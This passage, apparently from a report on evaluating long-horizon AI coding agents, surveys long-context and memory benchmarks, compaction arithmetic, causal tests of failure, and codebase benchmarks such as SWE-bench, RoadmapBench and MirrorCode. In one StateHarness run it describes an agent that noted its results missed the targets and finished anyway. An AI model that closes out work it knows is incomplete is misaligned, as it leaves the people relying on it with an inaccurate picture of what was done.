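- Planning error: it does things in a harmful order, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete.
- Catastrophic forgetting: it overlooks a rule that is still in view, such as never to touch the payments data.
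- History error accumulation: it builds on an early mistake, such as a table that still contains deleted records.
- Memory limitation: it loses information that no longer fits in its context window.

A language model did most of the labelling. To check the categories, two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement was κ = 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model's agreement with one human annotator, also on 40 runs, was 0.84. The labels therefore seem reasonably repeatable, but the model may have learned that annotator's habits, since it agreed with one person more than the two experts agreed with each other. Forgetting, memory limitation and false assumptions together make up only 27.5% of the failures, although Wang and colleagues name forgetting as one of the main bottlenecks on long tasks.

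Finding the moment when a run went wrong is harder still. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) assembled 2,518 long agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of those runs. A model's explanation of a transcript is therefore useful mainly as a source of ideas to test.

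### When the baseline is wrong

The product baseline can also be too low. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in which an agent works with a company's systems by sending requests to them. They multiplied each model's pass rates on the separate subtasks, which gave a prediction of 41.4% for the longest chains. The models completed 74.4%, for a residual of −0.59. (Both figures leave out two groups of chains with many lengths that no model could pass.)

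Part of the reason is the grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on are right, so the agent need not do everything that the separate tests require. Successful runs of 20 subtasks took a median of only 14 requests. The other part is that a model that can handle the early subtasks in a system tends to handle the later ones too, so its failures cluster.

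When successes and failures cluster like this, multiplying per-step success rates can give the wrong overall rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the true rate is zero if success at one step always comes with failure at the other, and 50% if the two always succeed or fail together. Multiplying is exact only if each rate is the step's chance of success in real runs where the earlier steps succeeded.

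A checkpoint may not match the states the agent would reach on its own. Suppose the agent puts the currencies in a separate table and its schema passes the check. The checkpoint for the storage code comes from an engineer's reference solution, which has a currency column in the invoices table. The pass rate measured for the storage stage then describes a task this agent would never have faced. The agent may also go back and correct an error, which multiplying the stages' pass rates does not account for. In both cases, Peng and colleagues suggest simulating the moves from one state to the next instead of multiplying.

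Other choices can produce a gap even if performance doesn't decline. A checkpoint tells the agent what the next stage is, while in the full task the agent has to work that out. Four fresh starts may also give the agent four budgets instead of one. The baseline is also useless if it is close to zero. With 20 stages at 80% success each, it predicts 1.2%, so a series of failed runs would not show whether performance declined. Peng and colleagues advise dividing the task in several reasonable ways and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

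### Tests that can find the cause

The residual shows that full runs differ from the prediction, but not why. To find the cause, the team has to change one thing and run the task again. The two most useful changes are a context reset, which clears the conversation at each stage but keeps the agent's code, and a repaired state, which replaces the code with a correct version but keeps the conversation. These two, the natural run and the clean checkpoint make four conditions. ChainSWE includes three of them, with these average pass rates per bug.

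| | Conversation kept | Conversation cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Correct code | Not tested | 58.9% |

Clearing the conversation made almost no difference unless the code was also corrected, which suggests that the state of the code was the main cause for these models. GPT-5.5 did better when it kept its conversation (46.8%) than when it was cleared (42.2%). The corrected code also came with tests for the earlier bugs, which may have helped. Almost all the chains had only three bugs, so a much longer conversation could still hurt performance.

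Observation alone can mislead about whether compaction causes failures. Peng and colleagues cite a test of very large software projects in which none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without it. Compaction may have caused the failures, but it also happens mainly in runs that have already gone on for a long time, often because they are going badly. Separating these explanations requires running the same tasks with and without compaction.

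If a context reset helps, the team still won't know whether the length of the history or its content caused the problem. A suitable control, used in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), is to insert irrelevant text and compare the result with that of the history under test. The irrelevant text should be at least as long as the history.

If repairing the state raises the pass rate, an engineer should check the schema before the agent builds on it. If resetting the context raises the pass rate, the agent should start each stage in a new session with a short written handover. If neither helps, the most likely remaining explanation is that the agent cannot identify the stages on its own, which the team can test by listing them in the instructions.

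## Testing long inputs and memory across sessions

If a context reset helps the agent that is changing the invoicing software, the problem is probably in what the agent reads or remembers. The team can test reading and memory separately from the rest of the job. It can test reading by giving a model a long text and asking questions about it, and memory by removing the text and checking what the agent can still use.

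### What a large context window guarantees

A model that accepts a million tokens may still overlook most of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, on a test called MRCR v2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% with inputs near the limit of their million-token context windows. In this test, the model reads a long conversation containing eight similar requests, for example for poems on the same topic, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the second.

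The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-5.4's figure covers inputs from 512,000 tokens upwards, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. The older GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but even a near-perfect score is evidence only for the lengths tested. GPT-5.2's window ended at 256,000 tokens, so nobody could test it on longer inputs.

### Finding one passage

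The simplest long-input test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. If a model fails, nobody should trust it with harder work at that length. A pass proves much less, because the question usually repeats words from the sentence and the model can ignore everything else. Strong models now get near-perfect scores on the test (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

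Early results showed that the position of the relevant passage affected accuracy. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle.

"Lost in the Middle" also reports two useful controls. Without any passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly answered 56.1% of the questions from what it had learned in training. With only the right passage, it correctly answered 88.3%. When the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, its accuracy could fall below what it scored with no passages at all.

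Later results on position are mixed. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 11 positions in 2025 and found no notable difference. But *General Decision Models* (October 2026) found the U shape again in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The two studies used different tasks, so position may matter only for some tasks. A careful tester puts the passage at several depths and reports the worst result along with the average.

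*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the words that the question and the planted sentence share. For example, the planted sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 36.7% accuracy on this task at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000.

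Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's sentence-question pairs require outside knowledge, so a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know where the museum is. Scores on short texts are a partial check on this. A model that scores 99.3% on short texts evidently has the knowledge, so its lower scores on longer texts must have another cause. The objection is stronger for a model that scores only 36.7% on short texts.

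### Context rot

In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Kelly Hong and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of input length by keeping the question and the planted sentence the same and changing only the amount of other text. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at eight lengths, in almost 195,000 calls.

In every experiment, accuracy fell as the input got longer. It fell faster when the planted sentence was less similar to the question, even though the stronger models had answered the same questions well on short inputs. Some experiments also included distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models often replied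 that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

Real work contains many distractors. The invoicing code probably has several functions that format an amount of money, and only one produces what the customer sees. A needle test with unrelated filler would therefore overstate how well a model would do in this codebase. Chroma's business benefits from the conclusion that models need carefully selected text, but it published its code so that others could check the results. The larger limitation is that the models it tested date from mid-2025.

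### Questions that need many passages

A harder kind of question depends on most of the text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds such questions from collections of short items that are easy to classify one at a time, such as positive or negative reviews. The model might have to count the positive ones, find the most common label among certain users, or tell whether a label became more frequent after a given date. Numerical answers earn partial credit of 0.75 raised to the size of the error, so a count that is off by one gets 0.75 and one that is off by five gets 0.24. A second set of questions uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, where fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells by hand.

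Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. On the questions about short items, Gemini 3 Pro clearly led at shorter lengths but was about level with Claude Sonnet by 256,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues found that the models could label the items but had trouble identifying the relevant ones and adding up the results.

In some failures, the model gave no answer. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the synthetic questions, and 56.3% of its sampled transcripts contained no answer. It apparently tried to label every item in writing and reached its output limit. Gemini models also exceeded their output limits on long inputs, and those responses scored zero. Testers should report unanswered questions separately, since a larger output limit might fix them.

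An agent could also avoid the problem by writing a program that sends each item to a model and counts the labels. A low score on *Oolong* therefore suggests that a model will struggle with a long file pasted into a chat, but it is weaker evidence about an agent with tools. The Dungeons & Dragons questions are harder to split up this way because the players often discuss the same event at several points.

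### Models with million-token windows in 2026

The best models now do very well at finding passages. Claude Opus 4.6 led the eight-request test with 76% in March 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The top scores are now close to the maximum at every length the test covers.

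Models score lower on harder tasks at the same input length. In GraphWalks, the model receives a list of links between points and has to follow them. Agentpedia, reporting Anthropic's June 2026 figures, gives Claude Mythos 5 an F1 score of 97.5 at a million tokens for finding the points that link directly to a given one, and 79.4 for searching outwards from a point. (F1 is high only if the model finds most of the right points and adds few wrong ones.) The search score was higher, 91.1, at 256,000 tokens. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger graph, which makes the search itself harder, so this difference does not measure the effect of length alone.

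Other tests from 2026 also suggest that performance depends on what the model has to do with the text:

- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers made the tasks harder.
- *LEAPS* (2026) compared three abilities between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly constant. State tracking, in which the model has to apply a long chain of changes, declined steadily. Learning a pattern from examples improved at first, because the longer text contained more examples, and then got worse.
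- *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a collection of documents and a search query. It put a right document first 95.0% of the time when there were 500 documents and 16.2% of the time when there were 10,000.

Scores on medical records differ most from the needle scores. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* has models write up long, fragmented records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. A response passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. In late 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41.7%. The best score for accuracy alone was 98.9%, but the best for completeness was 64.8%, so the leading models rarely wrote something false but often left something out. A needle test can't detect these omissions, because the question tells the model what to look for.

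The wording of the question also affects what a right answer shows. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) objects that most long-input tests grade only the final answer, which a model might reach by guessing or from its training. Its own test also asks for the lines of the input that support the answer. The team could easily do the same with its codebase by asking a model where the program rounds a total and checking both the answer and the line numbers.

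### Histories of tool use

Unlike a novel or a set of articles, an agent's record consists mostly of commands, program output and feedback, and each part depends on what the agent did before. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates such records automatically from a guessing game, so the correct answers are always known.

The game hides one Pokémon, and a simulated player must identify it. In each round, the player enters conditions into a search tool, gets a list of candidates and makes a guess. The game then gives feedback on every attribute of the guess, for example that its type is wrong and its total strength too low. A program plays both sides. Its settings control how often the player forgets a condition or searches too broadly, so that the game doesn't end too soon. The researchers cut the records into lengths from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, always at the end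 of a round, and ask eight types of question about them.

Two variations help to locate the cause of a failure. The first replaces all names with codes such as "Item_84", so that a model's knowledge of Pokémon doesn't help. The second changes what the search tool returns. In the concise format, the tool returns only the candidates that meet every condition, so a record of a given length contains hundreds of short rounds. In the verbose format, it returns a separate full list for each condition, so a record of the same length contains fewer, longer rounds.

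Of the models tested, Grok 4.1 held up best, staying above 50% even at 2 million tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 fell below 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40%. Fang and colleagues also calculated how much text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one question. These are GPT-4.1's results on records of 128,000 tokens each.

| Format | What the question is about | Text needed | Accuracy |
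|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback from the game | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback from the game | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Concise | Output of the search tool | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Output of the search tool | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls with each increase in the amount of text needed, although the total length stays the same. Four rows are too few to establish a general rule, and the questions differ in other ways too. But the pattern fits the results from GraphWalks and *Oolong*, and it explains why a passive retrieval test, which needs only one sentence, overstates how well models handle long inputs.

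The names also affected scores. In one task, the model must find the hidden target by combining the lists of candidates. GPT-4.1 solved roughly 30 to 40% of these cases on shorter records with real names, but almost every model scored near zero when codes replaced the names. Some of the apparent reasoning about the record was probably prior knowledge of Pokémon. A team testing agents on a famous open-source project could also mistake prior knowledge for reasoning.

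AgentLongBench still tests reading. The model answers one question about a finished record of a game it didn't play, so the results can't show whether it would have searched more sensibly. *LOCA-bench* (2026) partly addresses this by having agents use tools to explore an environment, such as a university's course system. It enlarges the environment while keeping the task the same. Together, the two tests distinguish failing to read a long record from failing to act well as the record grows.

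### How compaction and notes lose information

An agent that outgrows its context window has to rely on compaction, written notes or both. Compaction usually works like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the record. When the count reaches a limit, it interrupts the work.
2. It asks a model to summarise the record, including the goal, the work so far, the decisions and the next step.
3. It starts a new context with the original request, the summary and perhaps the last few actions.
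4. The agent carries on. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with the new work.

The main loss of information happens in step 2, because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what the agent will need. It may write that the currency column is now in the invoices table but leave out that the agent tried the customers table first and got errors. An agent that reads the summary a day later could try the customers table again. Step 4 adds to the loss, since the model can only summarise what earlier summaries kept.

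With written notes, the agent saves information to a file while it works, and reads the file at the start of the next session or searches it when necessary. The agent doesn't have to rewrite the notes each time, so a fact in the file stays there. But the agent may never write the fact down, or may write it down and not look it up. A note can also go out of date, for example if the agent renames a function listed in it.

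The method can greatly change a score. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's default harness. With an OpenAI harness that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both features changed together, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from compaction.

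### How many facts survive

If each compaction keeps any given fact with probability r, independently of the other compactions, the expected share of the original facts that survives k compactions is rᵏ.

| Compactions | r = 90% | r = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

If the agent learned 40 things about the invoicing software on the first morning and each compaction kept 90% of what remained, it would have about 14 of them left after ten compactions. Facts learned later go through fewer compactions. If the agent learned an equal number before each of the ten, 59% of all the facts would remain at the end.

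Suppose an agent that keeps written notes records a fact 95% of the time and finds it 90% of the time when it needs it. The fact is then available in 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of cases, however many sessions have passed. At a retention rate of 90% per compaction, notes beat compaction from the second compaction onwards. At 99%, notes are better only from the sixteenth. A team whose jobs need only one or two compactions may therefore gain nothing from a complicated note system.

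The formula is pessimistic in one respect. Summaries keep prominent facts more reliably than obscure ones, so facts that survive the first compaction are more likely to survive the next. An agent can also recover some lost facts by rereading the code, but it can't recover the reason for a decision unless someone wrote it there.

To measure r for its own harness, the team can take 100 facts from a real record, force a compaction and ask the agent about each fact without giving it access to the files. If the agent answers 90 correctly, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The team should repeat the test after several compactions, since r may change from one compaction to the next.

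### Recalling facts from earlier sessions

Most memory benchmarks work much like this measurement. LoCoMo gives a system a conversation between two people that spans up to 35 sessions. Some questions concern one session, some require combining several, and some are about when things happened. AgentLongBench's comparison of benchmarks lists LoCoMo's longest history at only 16,000 tokens, so a current model can read all of it. A high score therefore shows that the model can read a short text, but a memory system may have contributed nothing.

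*Context as an Environment* (2026) describes three sizes of LongMemEval, a benchmark that uses past chats between a user and an assistant. The smallest, Oracle, contains only the sessions with the evidence. S has about 50 sessions, or 115,000 tokens, and M has about 500 sessions, or 1.5 million tokens. Some questions ask for a fact that changed, such as the user's current address after a move, so a system that retrieves the first match gets them wrong. Because S fits into a million-token window, a tester who wants to study memory should use M or compare the memory system with a model that reads the whole history. A newer benchmark, BEAM, goes up to 10 million tokens, more than current context windows can hold.

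Memory systems can do badly in that comparison. Fang and colleagues added four of them, including standard document retrieval, to the same Qwen3 model and ran AgentLongBench. The plain model beat them at most lengths. One system, MemoryOS, was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind at longer lengths. The settings may partly explain this result, because each system passed only five retrieved pieces of text to the model, and many of the puzzles depend on every earlier clue. But those were the systems' usual settings, and a buyer might well leave them unchanged.

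### Using past experience to do better

Recall questions leave out the hardest part of remembering, which is noticing that an earlier fact matters. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) criticises most memory tests for giving the system an explicit question. At work, for example, an agent told to build a monthly report has to remember, without being asked, that the old invoices are all in dollars.

*Harness the Memory* (2026) lists what a long-running agent's memory has to do besides retrieval, such as replacing outdated values, dealing with contradictions and recording failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. LoCoMo mainly covers questions about time and links between sessions, and LongMemEval adds questions about updated facts. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent avoids repeating mistakes from earlier sessions.

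*MemoryArena* (2026) directly tests whether agents can use what they remember. Each task is split into subtasks in separate sessions, and the agent needs what it learned in earlier sessions to complete later ones. The tasks cover web navigation, planning around a person's preferences, searches that build on one another and step-by-step formal reasoning. Agents with nearly saturated scores on LoCoMo did poorly on MemoryArena, which is the best reason not to choose a memory system by its recall score. *Momento* (2026) takes a similar approach, with environments that persist between sessions and earlier conversations that should influence the agent's decisions.

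A good result on a later task doesn't prove that memory helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. *PAST-Bench* (2026) is about this problem of attribution. The simplest control is to run the later task both with the agent's memory and with an empty one. Suppose an agent builds the monthly report correctly in 30 of 50 runs with its notes from the currency change and in 20 of 50 without them. The gain is 20 points with a standard error of about 10, so it is probably real but could be small. A third condition, with notes from an unrelated project, would show whether the content matters or any notes make the agent more careful.

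### Keeping a project's state up to date

In software work, an agent has to remember the state of the project, which changes with every edit. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harness that maintains this state in files. The agent keeps four records: its current problem and working theory, a log of findings and decisions, a list of related files, and a list of methods that have failed. The harness uses fixed rules to assemble a short working brief from these records. Because no model summarises the history again, this avoids the repeated losses of compaction, and older entries stay in the log.

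Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a source file, the harness also searches the code for callers, tests and documents that the change might affect. If the agent keeps rereading the same file or ignores the brief for a long time, the harness can have a second model read the full log and suggest what the agent has overlooked.

Zou and colleagues compared this with the ordinary Claude Code agent, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both cases.

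| Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: chains of refactoring tasks completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: checks on related imports, calls and documents | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Five long terminal tasks: mean score | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: working tests broken | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: tokens recorded | 24,900 | 35,300 |
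| ChainSWE: time | 300 s | 383 s |

The improvement in related files is the most convincing, because that is what the records are for. It came from imports and documentation, while the checks on calls stayed at 93.3%. The gains in completed work are less certain. The percentages for chains match 5 and 6 out of 17, and those for bugs match 40 and 45 out of 114, so the few extra successes could easily be luck.

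On ChainSWE, the agent used 42% more tokens and took 28% longer. These increases are moderate, though the token count leaves out part of the second model's work. A rival system with separate manager, worker and auditor roles used 208,000 tokens and fixed fewer bugs (32.5%). The increase in broken tests is more worrying for anyone who maintains software, and better tracking of consequences should have led to fewer broken tests.

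Two runs show how the records can help and when they don't. In one, the agent reran the tests for the files it had changed, as the harness instructed, and found that a test its log showed as passing earlier now failed. It then replaced a broad fix with a narrow one. In the other, the agent noted that its results missed the targets, wrote that more work might be necessary and finished anyway. Zou and colleagues gave the agent each chain of bugs in one continuous session, so they didn't test whether the records would help an agent that starts a new session with nothing else. They also tested all the parts together, so it's unclear how much the records contributed compared with the instruction to rerun tests.

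### Telling a memory failure from a reasoning failure

Suppose an agent decides on Monday to leave old invoices in dollars, and on Wednesday it builds a client that shows them in each customer's current currency. It may have forgotten the decision, or it may have remembered it and written the wrong code. A tester can find out which by reminding the agent of the decision and running the step again.

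A single rerun could succeed by luck, so the team should run the step many times with and without the fact. It should also run the step with a reminder of an irrelevant decision, since any reminder might make the agent check its work. Finally, it should add Liu and colleagues' two controls, in which the agent gets only the evidence or no history at all. Here are invented results for 20 runs of each condition.

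| What the agent receives | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 6 |
| Full history and an irrelevant reminder | 7 |
| Full history and the missing decision | 15 |
| Only the decision and the files it needs | 17 |
| The files but no history | 1 |

Giving the agent the decision raises successes from 7 to 15, a gap of nearly three standard errors, so most of the failures were memory failures. In five runs, the agent had the decision in front of it and still got the step wrong, so better memory would not have helped. The last row confirms that the step depends on the history. If the agent had succeeded 15 times without the history, the step would not test memory.

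The difference between 15 and 17 could be chance, but a larger difference would mean that the long history itself hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports this effect. The matched-history experiments described earlier can then separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content.

Once the team knows that memory failed, it can look for the decision in the summary or the notes. If the decision isn't there, the harness has to save more or different information. Otherwise, the agent had the information and didn't use it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that, on terminal and customer-service tasks, memory helped mainly when it brought back a specific fact just as the agent was about to ignore it. In one case, a reminder of the airline's rules stopped the agent from changing a ticket that the customer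 had no right to change. For the invoicing agent, that would mean a reminder of the decision about old invoices when it opens the client's code, two days after writing the decision down.

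## Testing work on large codebases

A well-timed reminder helps an agent only if the agent can do the work. To find out whether it can, the team needs a test in which an agent edits a large codebase and a program checks the result. Most such tests derive from SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton published in 2024.

### From a bug report to a test item

SWE-bench takes its items from the history of open-source projects. When someone reports a bug in such a project, a developer usually responds with a pull request, a set of changes that the maintainers can review and merge. If the pull request fixes the bug and also adds tests for it, the researchers can turn it into an item:

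1. They restore the codebase to its state just before the fix.
2. They give the agent the bug report as its instructions and hide the fix and its tests.
3. The agent edits the code.
4. The harness runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the real fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether the agent has broken anything.

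The agent solves an item if both groups of tests pass. The original set has 2,294 items, all in Python. In 2024, OpenAI had developers review a sample and kept 500 items as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on this subset became the usual headline figure. In June 2026, the marketing company Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. The subset still contains faulty tests, which a later section covers.

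The codebases in SWE-bench Verified average about 254,000 lines, but the average fix changes only 38 lines in two or three files. Each item also covers a single issue and starts from code that experienced maintainers have kept in order. The agent never has to build on a decision it made the day before, so a high score is weak evidence that it could complete the currency change.

SWE-bench Pro is built the same way, but with larger fixes and several languages. It has 1,865 items, 731 of them public, and the average public fix changes 300 lines in seven files. Its paper reported a best score of 23.3%, from GPT-5, in September 2025. Singh's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos had reached 80.3% by mid-2026. The harnesses differed, but that can hardly explain a 57-point gap.

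### Upgrading a project to its next version

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole releases instead of single bug fixes. It uses 115 pairs of consecutive versions from 17 open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent starts from the older version, and its instructions list what the newer one added, usually in about five parts. One task takes Optuna, a library for tuning machine-learning models, from version 3.6 to 4.0. The versions came out 164 days apart, and the reference solution changes 164 files. The median task changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files, roughly a hundred times as many lines as the average fix in SWE-bench Verified.

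Each part has its own tests, so agents get two scores. The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which the agent gets every part right. The completion score is the average share of parts it gets right, with harder parts counting for more. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 13 models once on each task, with a two-hour limit.

| Model | Resolved rate | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 69% |
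| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 44% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 5.2% | 18% |

The completion score can separate models with similar resolved rates, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it can't be converted into a resolved rate. If Opus 4.7 had an independent 69% chance of completing each of five parts, it would finish only 16% of the tasks. It finished 39%, so its failures cluster in certain upgrades. Claude's resolved rate fell from 48% on the upgrades that touched the fewest files to 19% on those that touched the most. Across models, the average pass rate was 64% for parts that fix a bug and 36% for parts that create a new component.

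### How much the instructions give away

RoadmapBench's instructions specify function names, parameters, default values and error behaviour. Many real jobs start with much less detail. For example, a team may know that its customers want invoices in their own currency before anyone has decided which functions that will involve.

*LoLBench*, by Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), tested this earlier stage. They are a different group from the one that proposed the horizon residual. Large open-source projects discuss major changes in written proposals, which explain what users want and outline a design. One proposal was to replace the parser in CPython, the standard version of Python. The parser works out the structure of a program, and a developer who carries out the proposal has to find out what else in CPython depends on the old parser.

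The researchers selected 100 tasks, each a change to a system with at least 50,000 lines of code. Each change had to cover at least 1,000 lines in at least 10 files. The proposal had to predate the change and match exactly one merged pull request, which had to come with tests. The 29 systems that qualified average 2.4 million lines, and the proposals average about 5,000 words.

In September 2026, they reported results for six models in five harnesses, with a limit of six hours per task. Claude Opus 5 did best, resolving 14% of tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness. The median across the 28 combinations of model and harness was 2%. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 26.3% of the proposals' sections.

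Most often, the agents changed some of the right files and missed others. Almost all combinations changed between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human developers had changed. ChainSWE's agents also missed files in much smaller bug fixes. When Peng, Wu and colleagues gave the agents a list of files and interfaces from the reference solution, the resolved rate rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

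This suggests that the instructions matter at least as much as the number of lines changed. Opus 5 resolved far fewer tasks on LoLBench than Opus 4.7 did on RoadmapBench, even though Opus 5 is newer and the median LoLBench change is smaller (2,774 lines against 3,714). When the instructions listed the files and interfaces, Opus 5 resolved 34%, close to Opus 4.7's 39.1% on RoadmapBench. The comparison is rough because LoLBench's systems are different and generally larger.

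Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, found an even larger effect from a plan. Their 20 tasks cover building a project from scratch, adding a feature, fixing a bug and restructuring code. The projects average more than 15,000 lines, and an expert needs about 17 hours per task. Without help, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rates, at 16.7%. When a person gave Opus 4.6 a plan that contained no code, its pass rate rose to 58.3%. Letting the agent see its test results and try again raised it almost as much, to 55.0%. These figures may be optimistic for a team that hasn't done the work yet, because someone writing a plan for a solved task already knows where the difficulties are.

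The tasks would take a person a long time, but agents in Codex and Claude Code stopped after an average of 9 to 18 minutes. In all nine combinations of model and harness, the largest group of runs completed less than 30% of the steps. Most of these failures therefore can't be due to decline over many hours. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found agents that repeated a failing command, blamed the code for a problem in the environment, or broke existing features while adding new ones.

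### Building a program from nothing

Tests that start from an empty directory can be much longer. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, the agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and look at some example tests. Its version must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools.

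One benchmark task is to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark counts a task as solved only if every test passes. A single pass mark can be harsh on a large program, and a team would want to know what the failed test checks before deciding whether the failure matters.

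The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% at the benchmark's release in 2026, but that no model solved the most complex tasks. Scores on the current leaderboard are not comparable with those in the paper because Epoch AI now leaves out the small programs and allows most attempts 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as before, and up to seven days.

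Budgets this large can completely change a result. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents on samples from several benchmarks. These are the results without parallel helpers.

| Test | GPT-5.4 in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Kimi K3 in Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: items solved | 71.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| NL2Repo: projects built from a written description | 34.6% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
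| ProgramBench: programs rebuilt in full | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProgramBench: average share of tests passed | 53.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

ProgramBench is very similar to MirrorCode, because the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a version it can run. Yet Opus 5 passed almost no tests on ProgramBench, while the older Opus 4.7 nearly finished gotree on MirrorCode. The likely reason is the time limit, which was 40 minutes in the ProgramBench run that Li and colleagues describe in detail. Runs with Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lasted 39 and 40 minutes on average, while GPT-5.4 usually stopped after 23. The 0% score therefore mostly measures what an agent can deliver in 40 minutes, and would mislead anyone who wants to know what the agent can deliver in a week.

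Most of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are of this kind. For example, agents have to write a C compiler in Rust or build a working copy of Slack. Others involve training a model or speeding up a calculation. The task authors estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours, while the agents get 2 to 10. In June 2026, Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, and none passed more than 30% of its runs.

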